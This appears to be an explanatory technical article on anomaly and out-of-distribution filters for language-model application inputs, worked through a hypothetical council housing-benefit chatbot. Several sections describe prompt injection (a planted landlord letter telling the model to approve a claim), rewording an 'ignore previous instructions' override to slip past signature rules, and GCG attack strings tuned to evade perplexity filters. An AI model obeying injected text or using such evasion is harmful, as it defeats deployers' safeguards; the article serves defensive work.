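# Anomaly filters and out-of-distribution detectors for the inputs of language model applications

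## What an input filter does in a language model application

An input filter in a language model application examines what a user sends before the model acts on it, then lets the message through, blocks it or sends it elsewhere, for instance to a member of staff. Many filters look for specific content, such as hate speech or credit card numbers. An anomaly filter instead flags messages that differ too much from examples of ordinary use supplied by its builders.

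The approach suits products with a narrow job. The deployer, the company or agency that offers the product, usually states that job in a system prompt, a standing set of instructions sent to the model with every message. The requests that the deployer intends the product to handle make up its scope, and a request outside the scope is off-topic. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) concede in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* that "off-topic" loses much of its meaning when the system prompt effectively invites users to chat about anything.

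In a hypothetical example, a city council runs a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. The chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day. Of these, 9,790 are within its scope, 200 are harmless but unrelated to housing benefit (such as a request for a pasta recipe or maths homework), and 10 are attacks.

### The path of one message

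A tenant types into a housing-benefit application that her rent went up in June and asks whether she has to report it. The application first passes her message to the filter, which compares it with ordinary housing-benefit questions and doesn't flag it. The application then sends the message to the model along with the system prompt, and the tenant gets the model's answer a few seconds later.

Some applications also check the model's answer before the user sees it. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes Red Hat software that checks both inputs and outputs. In the paper's example, the detector screens for hateful and profane language. If it flags a message, the user gets a warning and the message never reaches the model. Otherwise, the message goes to the model, whose output then gets the same kind of check.

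If the filter runs before the model, the user has to wait for both in turn. OpenAI's developer tutorial *How to use guardrails* shortens the wait by starting them together and withholding the model's reply until the filter has finished. Its example is a chatbot for questions about cats and dogs. When a user writes that he wants to talk about horses, the model completes an answer, but the application discards it and shows a fixed message naming the permitted animals. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that only writes text, since nobody sees the discarded reply. It is less suitable when the model can also send an email or change a record, because the model may do so before the filter has finished.

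### Keeping to the job and stopping attacks

Deployers screen inputs for two purposes, and the same component often has to serve both. The first is to keep the application to its intended task. Chua and colleagues, whose project began at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, give the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code when a user asks for it. They count as off-topic any prompt irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. A user may send such a prompt without meaning harm, but it can still cause trouble for the deployer, for example if the chatbot gives unauthorised medical or legal advice.

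The second aim is to stop attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce output that its developers trained it to refuse or its deployer told it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction, and it can be in the user's message or in a document that the application retrieves. If the council's chatbot accepted uploads, a letter supposedly from a landlord might contain an instruction to treat the claim as approved.

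Developers and researchers define "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI applies the term to malicious code that a user hides for a later function to execute, and classes attempts to override the system prompt as jailbreaking. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, use the term more broadly, saying that a deployer may want to treat an attempt to get code out of a banking chatbot as a prompt injection. Chua and colleagues use nearly the same request as an example of an off-topic prompt. A reported success against "prompt injection" can therefore include messages that another team would class as harmless and off-topic. Lakara and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan Chase, built a prompt injection filter for a search engine over financial reports and an off-topic filter for a question-and-answer chatbot about a cash management product.

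### Listing the bad or learning the normal

Network security engineers faced this design choice long before language models existed. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes signature-based from anomaly-based detection. A signature is a pattern that matches a known threat, such as an email attachment with the filename of a known piece of malware. A signature-based detector compares each new item with a list of these patterns, so somebody must have seen and recorded an attack before the detector can recognize it.

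Signatures work well only on what is on the list. In the handbook's example, an attacker who renames "freepics.exe" to "freepics2.exe" gets past a rule that searches for the original name. In ordinary language, there are far more ways to reword a message. If the council blocks messages that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, an attacker can ask it to set aside the guidance it received earlier. The list can also block harmless messages. A crude rule that looks for "ignore" near "previous" would stop a tenant who asks the council to ignore her previous message because she has found the missing letter. Signatures are still useful when the unwanted content has a fixed form. The Red Hat software includes pattern-matching detectors for social security numbers, card numbers and email addresses.

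Anomaly-based detection flags activity that differs significantly from a profile of normal activity. Building the profile requires days or weeks of observed normal activity but no examples of attacks, so the method can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, which is its main attraction.

An anomaly detector's failures come from its profile of normal activity. Rare legitimate activity looks abnormal. The standard example in network security is a large monthly file transfer for maintenance that the training period missed. The council would have the same trouble if it collected its examples in autumn and sent every claimant a new form in April, because thousands of people would ask about a form that appears nowhere in the examples. The detector also misses attacks that resemble normal activity, and any attack that slipped into the examples becomes part of what it treats as normal. Analysts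 also find it hard to work out why an anomaly detector raised a particular alarm, whereas a signature points to the rule that matched.

### The parts of an anomaly filter

Anomaly filters differ in their mathematics but share a few parts. One is the reference set, the collection of normal inputs that the detector learns from or compares new inputs against. For the council, it might be 5,000 questions from past claimants.

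A detector needs a numerical representation of the text. A common choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The question about a rent increase in June would be near other questions about changes of circumstance, and the pasta recipe would be far from them. Long inputs may need to be split first, and the software that Misiura and colleagues describe has an optional component that divides them into spans.

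From the representation the detector computes an anomaly score, a single number that is higher the less an input resembles the reference set. A very simple score is the distance from the new message to the nearest reference example:

score(x) = the smallest distance between x and any example in the reference set

The threshold turns the score into a decision. If the rent question scores 0.12 and the pasta recipe 0.71 (invented numbers again), any threshold between the two will separate them, but messages that score 0.4 are harder to decide. The last part is the action the application takes on a flagged message, which may be to refuse it, steer the user back to the subject, or pass the message to a person. Chua and colleagues have their classifier output a probability so that each deployer can set the point of refusal or escalation to suit its own tolerance for risk.

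Researchers call an input out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlikely to have come from the process that produced the reference set, and in distribution when it is likely to have. The score estimates this by measuring how much the input differs from past use, and it does not account for whether the input is harmful.

Learning from normal examples alone is called one-class learning. An ordinary classifier learns from two labelled sets, say legitimate messages and attacks, and finds a boundary between them. A one-class learner gets only the first set and has to draw a boundary around it. Engineers use the technique to monitor machines such as helicopter gearboxes, which have many records of healthy running but few of catastrophic failure. One classic version finds the smallest sphere that encloses the training examples and treats anything outside it as abnormal. Since a single outlier could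 enlarge the sphere, practical versions allow a few training examples to fall outside it. The council is in a similar position to the engineers, with thousands of benefit questions and hardly any attacks. Another option is to generate the missing examples. Chua and colleagues and Lakara and colleagues both had language models write unwanted prompts, then trained ordinary two-class classifiers on the result.

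### Measuring how well a filter works

Suppose that on one day the council's filter flags 385 messages, as follows.

| Messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scope | 196 | 9,594 | 9,790 |
| Harmless but off-topic | 184 | 16 | 200 |
| Attacks | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 385 | 9,615 | 10,000 |

The off-topic messages and the attacks together make up 210 unwanted inputs. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of unwanted inputs that the filter flags, 189 of 210, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the filter flags, 196 of 9,790, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unwanted, 189 of 385, or 49%. About half of the people this filter interrupts had asked a legitimate question, even though it flags only 2% of legitimate inputs, because legitimate inputs far outnumber unwanted ones.

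The filter caught only five of the ten attacks, but this had little effect on the overall detection rate of 90% because there were twenty times as many off-topic messages. For a deployer who cares only about attacks, the relevant figure is the 50% detection rate in the attack row.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the filter handles correctly, is nearly useless here. The council's filter gets 9,783 messages right, or 97.8%, but a filter that flagged nothing would get 97.9%. Lakara and colleagues tested Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, on 154 legitimate and 46 off-topic queries. Its accuracy was 77% without their training data and 76% with it. A filter that passed all 200 queries would also score 77%, so the small drop doesn't show that training made the model worse.

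Their other measure, macro F1, distinguishes the two. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for the unwanted class and one for the legitimate class. An F1 score combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 0.64 for the council's filter. Training raised the model's macro F1 from 0.44 to 0.66, and a filter that flagged nothing would again score 0.44.

Each of these figures describes the detector at one threshold, while the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted message has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. The council's day contains 210 × 9,790 = 2,055,900 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the detector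 ranks correctly, again counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUROC compares one unwanted input with one legitimate input at a time, so it doesn't reflect how rare unwanted inputs are. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) therefore also reports AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which does depend on the proportion of unwanted inputs. Its test sets held one anomaly for every five normal examples. The council receives one unwanted message for every 47 legitimate ones, so even an AUPR from such a test would overstate how well the filter performs on the council's messages.

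FPR@95 is the measure most likely to be misread, because papers use the label for two different errors. It stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", so its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. In security work, the positive is usually the attack. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which applies OOD detection to harmful prompts, uses this convention, so its FPR@95 is the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when it is strict enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. Many OOD papers treat the normal input as the positive. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), FPR@95 is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* is also an OOD paper, but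 it treats the anomaly as the positive.

Two papers that each report an FPR@95 of 10% can imply very different results for the council, depending on which class they treat as the positive. If unwanted messages are the positives, the filter catches about 200 of the 210 and stops 979 legitimate messages a day. If legitimate messages are the positives, it stops about 490 of them and lets 21 unwanted messages through. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided that the score is reversed along with the labels. AUPR depends on the convention, and *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* reports it twice, once with each class as the positive.

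## What counts as normal for one application

A request for a pasta recipe is unusual for a council's housing benefit chatbot but ordinary for a cookery site, so whether it is out of distribution (OOD) depends on which distribution is meant. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal warn that researchers use the term ambiguously and may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. For the council's chatbot, the distribution could be the text used to pretrain the underlying model, the examples later used to fine-tune it, or the messages the council intends the chatbot to handle.

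### Three possible references

Pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a language model first learns, is a poor reference for what counts as normal in one application. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that these collections are so large that it is difficult to say what they left out. They almost certainly include recipes and Python code, so a filter that flagged only what was missing from them would pass nearly everything the council wants to stop. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) created a clear case of unfamiliar input by training a model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of stories generated by GPT-4 and expected to contain no typos, and then putting typos into the test inputs. A council that rents a commercial model can't do anything similar.

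Fine-tuning data, the task-specific data used to train an existing model further, matters more when the model is small and specialised. Suppose the council also runs a small model that sorts letters into new claims, changes of circumstance and appeals. It will put any letter into one of those categories, even a complaint about a noisy neighbour. The letters it was fine-tuned on are the right reference here, because the council only has evidence that the model works on letters like them.

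Model performance outside that region varies a good deal. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned a language model on one dataset and tested it on related ones. A model that judged whether film reviews were positive scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. The score of a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on a different dataset. So a letter unlike the training letters is suspect, but the model may still sort it correctly. For this reason, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that designers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, and warns that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

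Most deployers, though, build on a general model that can write a good pasta recipe. The council objects to the model writing one at all, and that objection has nothing to do with either kind of training data. The reference for normal requests therefore has to come from the application's job. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, treat an AI system's scope as inducing a distribution of requests, and ask whether a new request follows that distribution.

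Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, since it exists only as the council's intention. The council has its past messages instead, and these include things it doesn't want. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a benchmark of scanned documents in which memos counted as abnormal, but the reference set still contained memos. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, which means that it ranked memos as more normal than ordinary documents about two times in three. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The council risks the same failure if it copies its logs into the reference set without removing the recipe requests.

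Past messages also contain too little of some things. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a detector's score for an image moves when researchers redraw the reference set. For a detector that measures distance to the average of the nearest group, the main term is

instability ≈ spread of the group in the direction of the new input / √(number of examples in the group)

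Lee and Kang use the instability to estimate the probability that another draw would reverse the verdict. This probability is roughly Φ(−|score − threshold| / instability), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a message scores 0.05 below the threshold and the instability is also 0.05, the chance of a reversal is 16%. Four times as many examples would halve the instability and cut the chance to about 2%. The groups in their collection of skin images ranged from 80 to 4,693 examples. The council's past messages would be similarly uneven, with thousands of questions about rent and a handful about houseboats. Lee and Kang tested only images, so the formula may fit text less well.

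### A change of subject and a change of style

A typical message to the council's chatbot is "My rent went up in June. Do I need to tell you?" Another tenant might write "rents gone up since june do i av to tell yous", and a third might ask in Polish or paste in a table of payments. All of them want the same answer. The message "My passport ran out in June. Do I need to renew it?" has almost the same form as the first, but the chatbot isn't meant to answer it. A detector may react to differences in form or in subject, while the council mostly cares about the subject.

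Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which carry information about the label a classifier has to predict, and background features, which don't. Inputs can shift in either kind of feature. For example, a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, and a change from news prose to tweets is a background shift.

They then compared two detectors. One used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The other treated low confidence from a classifier as a sign of unusual input. The table gives the AUROC for four of their fourteen main pairs of datasets.

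| Normal data | Unusual data | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other Wikipedia categories | Semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Background | 0.97 | 0.76 |

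Perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. The evidence is thinner for semantic shifts, the kind the council cares about, because only two pairs tested them. If the pattern holds, a perplexity filter built from the council's past questions would react more readily to a tenant's dialect than to the question about the passport. Slight differences in wording may not trigger the filter, since perplexity scored 0.44, a little worse than chance, when the test examples differed by one misspelled word.

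These results need care when applied to a chatbot, because what counts as background depends on the task. Moving from films to restaurants would normally be called a change of subject, but it is a change of background for a classifier that only predicts whether the writer was pleased. For the council, the label to predict is whether the chatbot should answer, so the subject is semantic and the dialect is background. Arora and colleagues also excluded inputs meant for a different task, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for. Chua and colleagues' example of asking a healthcare chatbot for Python code is such an input.

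Based on the accuracy figures, it seems practical to accept inputs in a new style if the model handles that style well, because blocking them would lose good answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model may then be a better use of effort than detecting the shift.

### Unusual and unacceptable

In the table below, "acceptable" means that the council wants the chatbot to answer, and "usual" means that the message resembles the reference set.

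| | Usual | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable** | "My rent went up in June. Do I need to tell you?" | "I live on a narrowboat. Does housing benefit cover my mooring fee?" |
| **Unacceptable** | "My partner moved in last month. How do I keep that off my claim?" | "Give me a recipe for pasta with aubergines." |

An anomaly score measures how unusual a message is, but the council wants to know whether to allow it. The filter handles the rent question and the recipe correctly, but it may stop the narrowboat owner and will probably pass the tenant who wants to hide her partner. Adjusting the threshold won't fix both errors, because a limit strict enough to catch the question about the partner would also stop many honest questions about changes in a household. The council would need data to find out how often unusual messages are harmful.

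Some messages are hard to classify as normal or abnormal. Suppose a claimant asks in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, how to report a new baby. Her question is plainly about housing benefit, but the reference set may contain no Tigrinya. Chua and colleagues included multilingual prompts in their synthetic data, but they worked mainly in English and caution that other languages may need their own data. The council could add examples in Tigrinya or translate messages before filtering them. It could also decide to serve only English speakers, which would put the message out of scope, but it should make that choice deliberately rather than let it depend on which messages it happened to collect.

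It is unclear whether a very short message is normal when it is read on its own. "June" means little by itself, but it is a normal reply if the chatbot has just asked when the rent went up. A definition of normal therefore has to cover a message together with the conversation before it. Chua and colleagues anticipated very short and vague prompts, but their classifier takes only the system prompt and one user prompt, and they list longer dialogues among the complications they have yet to address.

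A tenant in arrears might stop partway through her claim and write that she can't see the point of going on. A good detector would flag the message because it isn't a question about housing benefit, but a stock reply that the chatbot only discusses housing benefit would be awful. The message fits neither row of the table, because the council doesn't want the model to handle it alone but very much wants a member of staff to see it. A useful statement of scope has to specify where such messages go, as well as which ones the chatbot answers.

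The request to hide a partner is the opposite case. It is out of scope because the council doesn't intend to help with fraud, but it has the same subject and vocabulary as an honest request. Shaheen and Mendelson's formulation fails here because a distribution describes what people are likely to ask, not what the council has decided to answer. The council needs a separate check for fraud, or a model that refuses to help with it.

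### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that the usual methods measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution, which is what a detector is supposed to determine. Their argument mainly concerns detectors built on a classifier trained only on normal data, such as the council's letter sorter, and most of their experiments use images.

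Li and colleagues argue that such a classifier needs to learn only the features that tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped almost completely in its internal representation. A detector that measured distance in that representation had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

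Even when the right features are present, a distance measure has to weight them. The best weighting depends on the abnormal data, so a detector that has only normal examples can't choose it. When the researchers let one detector use the abnormal images to choose the most informative directions in the representation, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one abnormal dataset made detection worse on others.

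Classifier confidence has a different flaw, because it reflects which label fits best and not whether any label fits. A normal photograph can leave a classifier unsure because it shows several objects, and a strange input can strongly resemble one class. In their test on text, Li and colleagues used a language model that was 96% accurate at judging how two sentences relate. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pairs, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 95% of the examples from one other dataset and more than 92% from a second.

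The last step concerns models that estimate how probable an input is under normal use. Even a perfect estimate of that probability leaves out half of what is needed. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is abnormal ∝ p(x | abnormal) / p(x | normal)

and the normal data supply only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data from a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the normal curve, so a detector based on it gives them the same score. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the abnormal curve as under the normal one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the normal curve. Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92 in this example, and ranking by a perfect model of the normal data gives 0.86.

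Li and colleagues conclude that small repairs are not enough. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the foreign inputs that came later. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but did badly on hamsters and mice. Performance improved only slowly with model size. On a hard test, the largest model still had an error of over 5% that no distance measured in its representation could have removed.

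This argument is strong against the letter sorter but weaker against a filter that uses general-purpose embeddings, because training on many kinds of text encourages an embedding model to separate recipes from rent. The point about weighting still applies. An embedding can reflect language and tone as well as subject, and a plain distance counts them all, which causes the problem with the message in dialect. Li and colleagues also distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ markedly from the rest and doesn't necessarily imply a different source. A council can safely have staff read its oddest messages each week, but it would be wrong to treat oddness as proof that a message is off-topic or hostile.

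Other researchers partly agree. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accept that density alone fails but defend the likelihood ratio as principled. To use it, the council would need a second collection of text to represent unwanted messages. Balachandran responds directly to Li and colleagues and calls the two findings complementary, explaining that the failure on memos came from a badly built benchmark and disappeared when the benchmark was corrected. The corrected tests still give Li and colleagues' argument some support. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier with labels for both kinds of input separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector limited to normal data matched it.

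### When the scope is wide

Suppose the council extends its chatbot to parking, planning, libraries and school meals. The reference set now needs examples of each, which brings it closer to unwanted messages. The request for a pasta recipe, which used to be far from every example, is now close to questions about the school lunch menu. A threshold loose enough for the new services will let more of the old off-topic messages through.

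Shaheen and Mendelson ran into a similar difficulty. Their detector learns which internal features of Google's Gemma 2 model become active, layer by layer, on in-scope messages. It was competitive with a strong existing method on three datasets with fairly broad, coherent categories. With the smaller version of the model, it did much worse on CLINC150, whose messages cover 150 specific purposes from banking to technical instructions. They attribute the drop to features too coarse to tell so many purposes apart, so a finer representation might recover some of the loss.

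A general assistant is the extreme case because its deployer intends it for tasks as different as writing recipes, correcting Polish text and debugging Python. Its intended inputs are therefore nearly as broad as the pretraining data and just as hard to define. Random strings and encoded files would still look unusual, but a user may have a good reason to ask about either. The deployer can forbid particular uses, such as help with fraud, but has to name them and build filters for them.

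## Detectors that measure how improbable or how distant an input is

A detector that has only normal messages to learn from can score a new message by how improbable it is under a language model, or by how far its embedding is from those of the reference set. The council could build either kind of detector from its past questions and a freely available model.

### Perplexity

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how badly a model predicted a whole text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the formula for a text x of t tokens as

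PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose that a model gives the four tokens of "My rent went up" the probabilities 0.02, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 (invented numbers). Their natural logarithms are −3.91, −4.61, −2.30 and −0.69, which average −2.88, so the perplexity is exp(2.88), or about 17.8. The model did as well as if it had been guessing among 18 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token were "zqx", with a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity would be 266.

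In a long message, the average can hide a short burst of nonsense. For example, if a message has 180 ordinary tokens whose negative log probabilities average 3, followed by 20 strange ones that average 8, its perplexity is 33, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. Many legitimate messages would also score 33. A filter can instead split the message into windows of ten tokens and use the highest perplexity among them, which here is nearly 3,000. However, ten tokens are a small sample, so a window containing a postcode and a claim number may also have a high perplexity.

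### The first perplexity filters

Researchers took up perplexity filters in 2023 after Zou and colleagues published an automated attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens until a model stops refusing. The strings are mostly gibberish, so they have very high perplexity.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filter therefore passed all of those requests in their original form and could only catch the gibberish strings that attacks added to them. At most 1% of the attacks on any model got past the filter when it scored whole prompts, and none did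 when it scored ten-token windows.

The filters also flagged many innocent prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to about 16% across the five models. At 8.9%, the council would interrupt about 870 legitimate messages a day to catch some of its ten attacks, though it could do better by setting the threshold on its own messages. Jain and colleagues considered losing one ordinary query in ten untenable, and suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

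They also tried attacks designed to evade the filter. The attacker's program now minimised

(1 − α) × (failure to break the model) + α × (perplexity of the string)

so a larger α meant more readable strings. At α = 0.1, the attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed filter only about 20% of the time. By then it had also lost most of its force, succeeding about as often as the harmful request with no string attached. Shortening the string helped the attacker. A ten-token string succeeded against the models 52% of the time, compared with 32% for a 20-token string, and it passed the windowed filter more often as well. These results depend on the search programs available in 2023, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, and they say little about an attacker who writes ordinary sentences.

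Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of 1,407 prompts from the GCG program, 79 jailbreaks written by people, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. The calculation gave no number for some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "thanks".

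The attack strings made their prompts long, while many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length in tokens. It scored 94.2% on F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to the detection rate, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone. On the test data, it caught 355 of 359 working machine-generated attack prompts. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexities were similar to those of regular text.

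Adding length would let the council's filter accept the reply "June", but it wouldn't help with a long message in Polish if the scoring model handled Polish badly. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which presents a method for recognising machine-written text, provides some evidence of this problem. When it replaced its usual scoring model with GPT-2, performance fell, particularly on multilingual text, because GPT-2 learned mostly from English and gives less stable estimates for other languages. The false positive rate also rose by about six percentage points. A perplexity threshold therefore depends on the model that produced the scores, and the council would have to reset the threshold if it changed the model.

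Later tests on newer models also found that perplexity is better at detecting gibberish attacks than fluent ones. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter for emails that the model retrieves, some of which contained hostile instructions. The filter worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. It could also raise false alarms on web addresses, code and mathematics, which are improbable as prose but common in emails. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 inputs before and after an attack called BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine inputs and the highest perplexity of two. Perplexity also varied so much between inputs that a filter with any single threshold would have made many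 errors.

A general model's perplexity mostly measures whether a text is fluent. The council's pasta recipe and the question about hiding a partner are both fluent. Training the scoring model on the council's own questions would make its scores depend more on subject, but a similar detector was poor at detecting new subjects in Arora and colleagues' tests. Another remedy is to compare a fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of its base model, which cancels some of the effect of fluency.

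### Why a probable input may still be foreign

A perplexity filter assumes that an input with low perplexity is normal. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains why this assumption can fail, starting from a puzzling result with image models. A model called Glow, trained on pictures of frogs, ships, trucks and the like, gives a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training pictures. Yet the images it generates never show house numbers.

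A biased coin shows how both can be true. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But about 17 trillion sequences have exactly 90 heads, and together they turn up 13% of the time, whereas 100 heads turns up about once in 38,000 attempts. Anyone who saw 100 heads would be right to suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable.

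The typical set is the set of outcomes whose probability is close to that of the outcomes the source usually produces. For a bell curve in d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √d from it. With 1,024 dimensions, a common embedding size, that distance is 32. A point exactly at the mean would therefore be a very strange sample, despite having the highest density.

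Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's probability is typical, which means that it may be neither too low nor too high. For a batch of inputs, which may contain just one, the test accepts the batch if

| (average of −log p(x) over the batch) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, the average value of −log p(x) for normal data, which they estimate from the training examples. To choose ε, they draw many batches from normal examples held out of training, compute the left-hand side for each batch, and set ε so that nearly all of the batches pass.

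Alon and Kamfonas found the same problem in text. Some of their machine-made prompts still ended in 20 spaced exclamation marks, the filler from which the attack program starts its search. Their perplexity was below 18, because after a few exclamation marks in a row a model gives a high probability to another. Alon and Kamfonas ignored these prompts because they didn't work as attacks, but they are still anomalous, since nobody writes to a council like that. An ordinary perplexity filter passes them, while one with both an upper and a lower limit could catch them.

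The two-sided test still reduces each message to one number, so the passport question passes if it has the same log probability as an average housing-benefit question. More generally, Nalisnick and colleagues state that the test can miss foreign data whose typical set lies inside that of the normal model. This overlap is more likely when the model covers varied data, because its typical set is larger. Widening the council's scope would therefore weaken this test too. In their experiments, the test recognised foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of image collections varied drastically with the type of generative model. *Trust The Typical* later applied typicality to harmful prompts.

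### Distance from the average message

An embedding represents a message as a list of numbers. The simplest detector averages the embeddings of the reference set and measures how far a new message's embedding is from that average. Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, but normal messages usually vary much more in some directions than in others.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If z is the embedding of the new message, μ the average of the reference set, and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how the directions vary together, then

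d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, the average is (0, 0), and the reference messages vary independently with standard deviations of 2 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the average. The Mahalanobis distance here divides each coordinate by its standard deviation first, so (2, 0) scores 1, which is common for reference messages, and (0, 2) scores 4, which is very unusual.

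If the council's past messages vary widely in tone but little in subject, differences in tone will add little to the distance and differences in subject will add a lot, as the council would like. The same weighting becomes a problem if nearly all those messages are in standard English, because dialect then varies little and differences in it count heavily. Using the covariance matrix therefore doesn't resolve Li and colleagues' objection about weighting, since the weights reflect only how normal messages vary.

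Estimating the matrix also takes a fair amount of data. With 1,024 dimensions it has 524,800 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more examples than dimensions. The council's 5,000 questions are enough to compute it, though many entries would be rough estimates. The method also assumes that normal messages form one cloud around one average. The council's questions more likely form several groups, on topics such as rent, new partners and appeals, and the average of all of them may not be close to any question people have asked.

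### Distance from the nearest examples

Nearest-neighbour detectors score a message by its distance to the closest reference example, or to the k-th closest, so they do not assume that the reference examples form a single cluster. A question about appeals can pass as normal if it resembles other questions about appeals in the reference set, even if it is unlike the rest of the examples.

A larger k reduces the influence of stray examples but also makes rare legitimate questions look stranger. If one request for a pasta recipe slipped into the council's reference set, a detector with k = 1 would pass the next recipe request because it is very close to that example. With k = 5, the detector measures the distance to the fifth-closest example, which is probably about housing benefit and far away, so it flags the recipe request. But the narrowboat owner's question also looks stranger with k =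 5 if only two earlier claimants asked about mooring fees.

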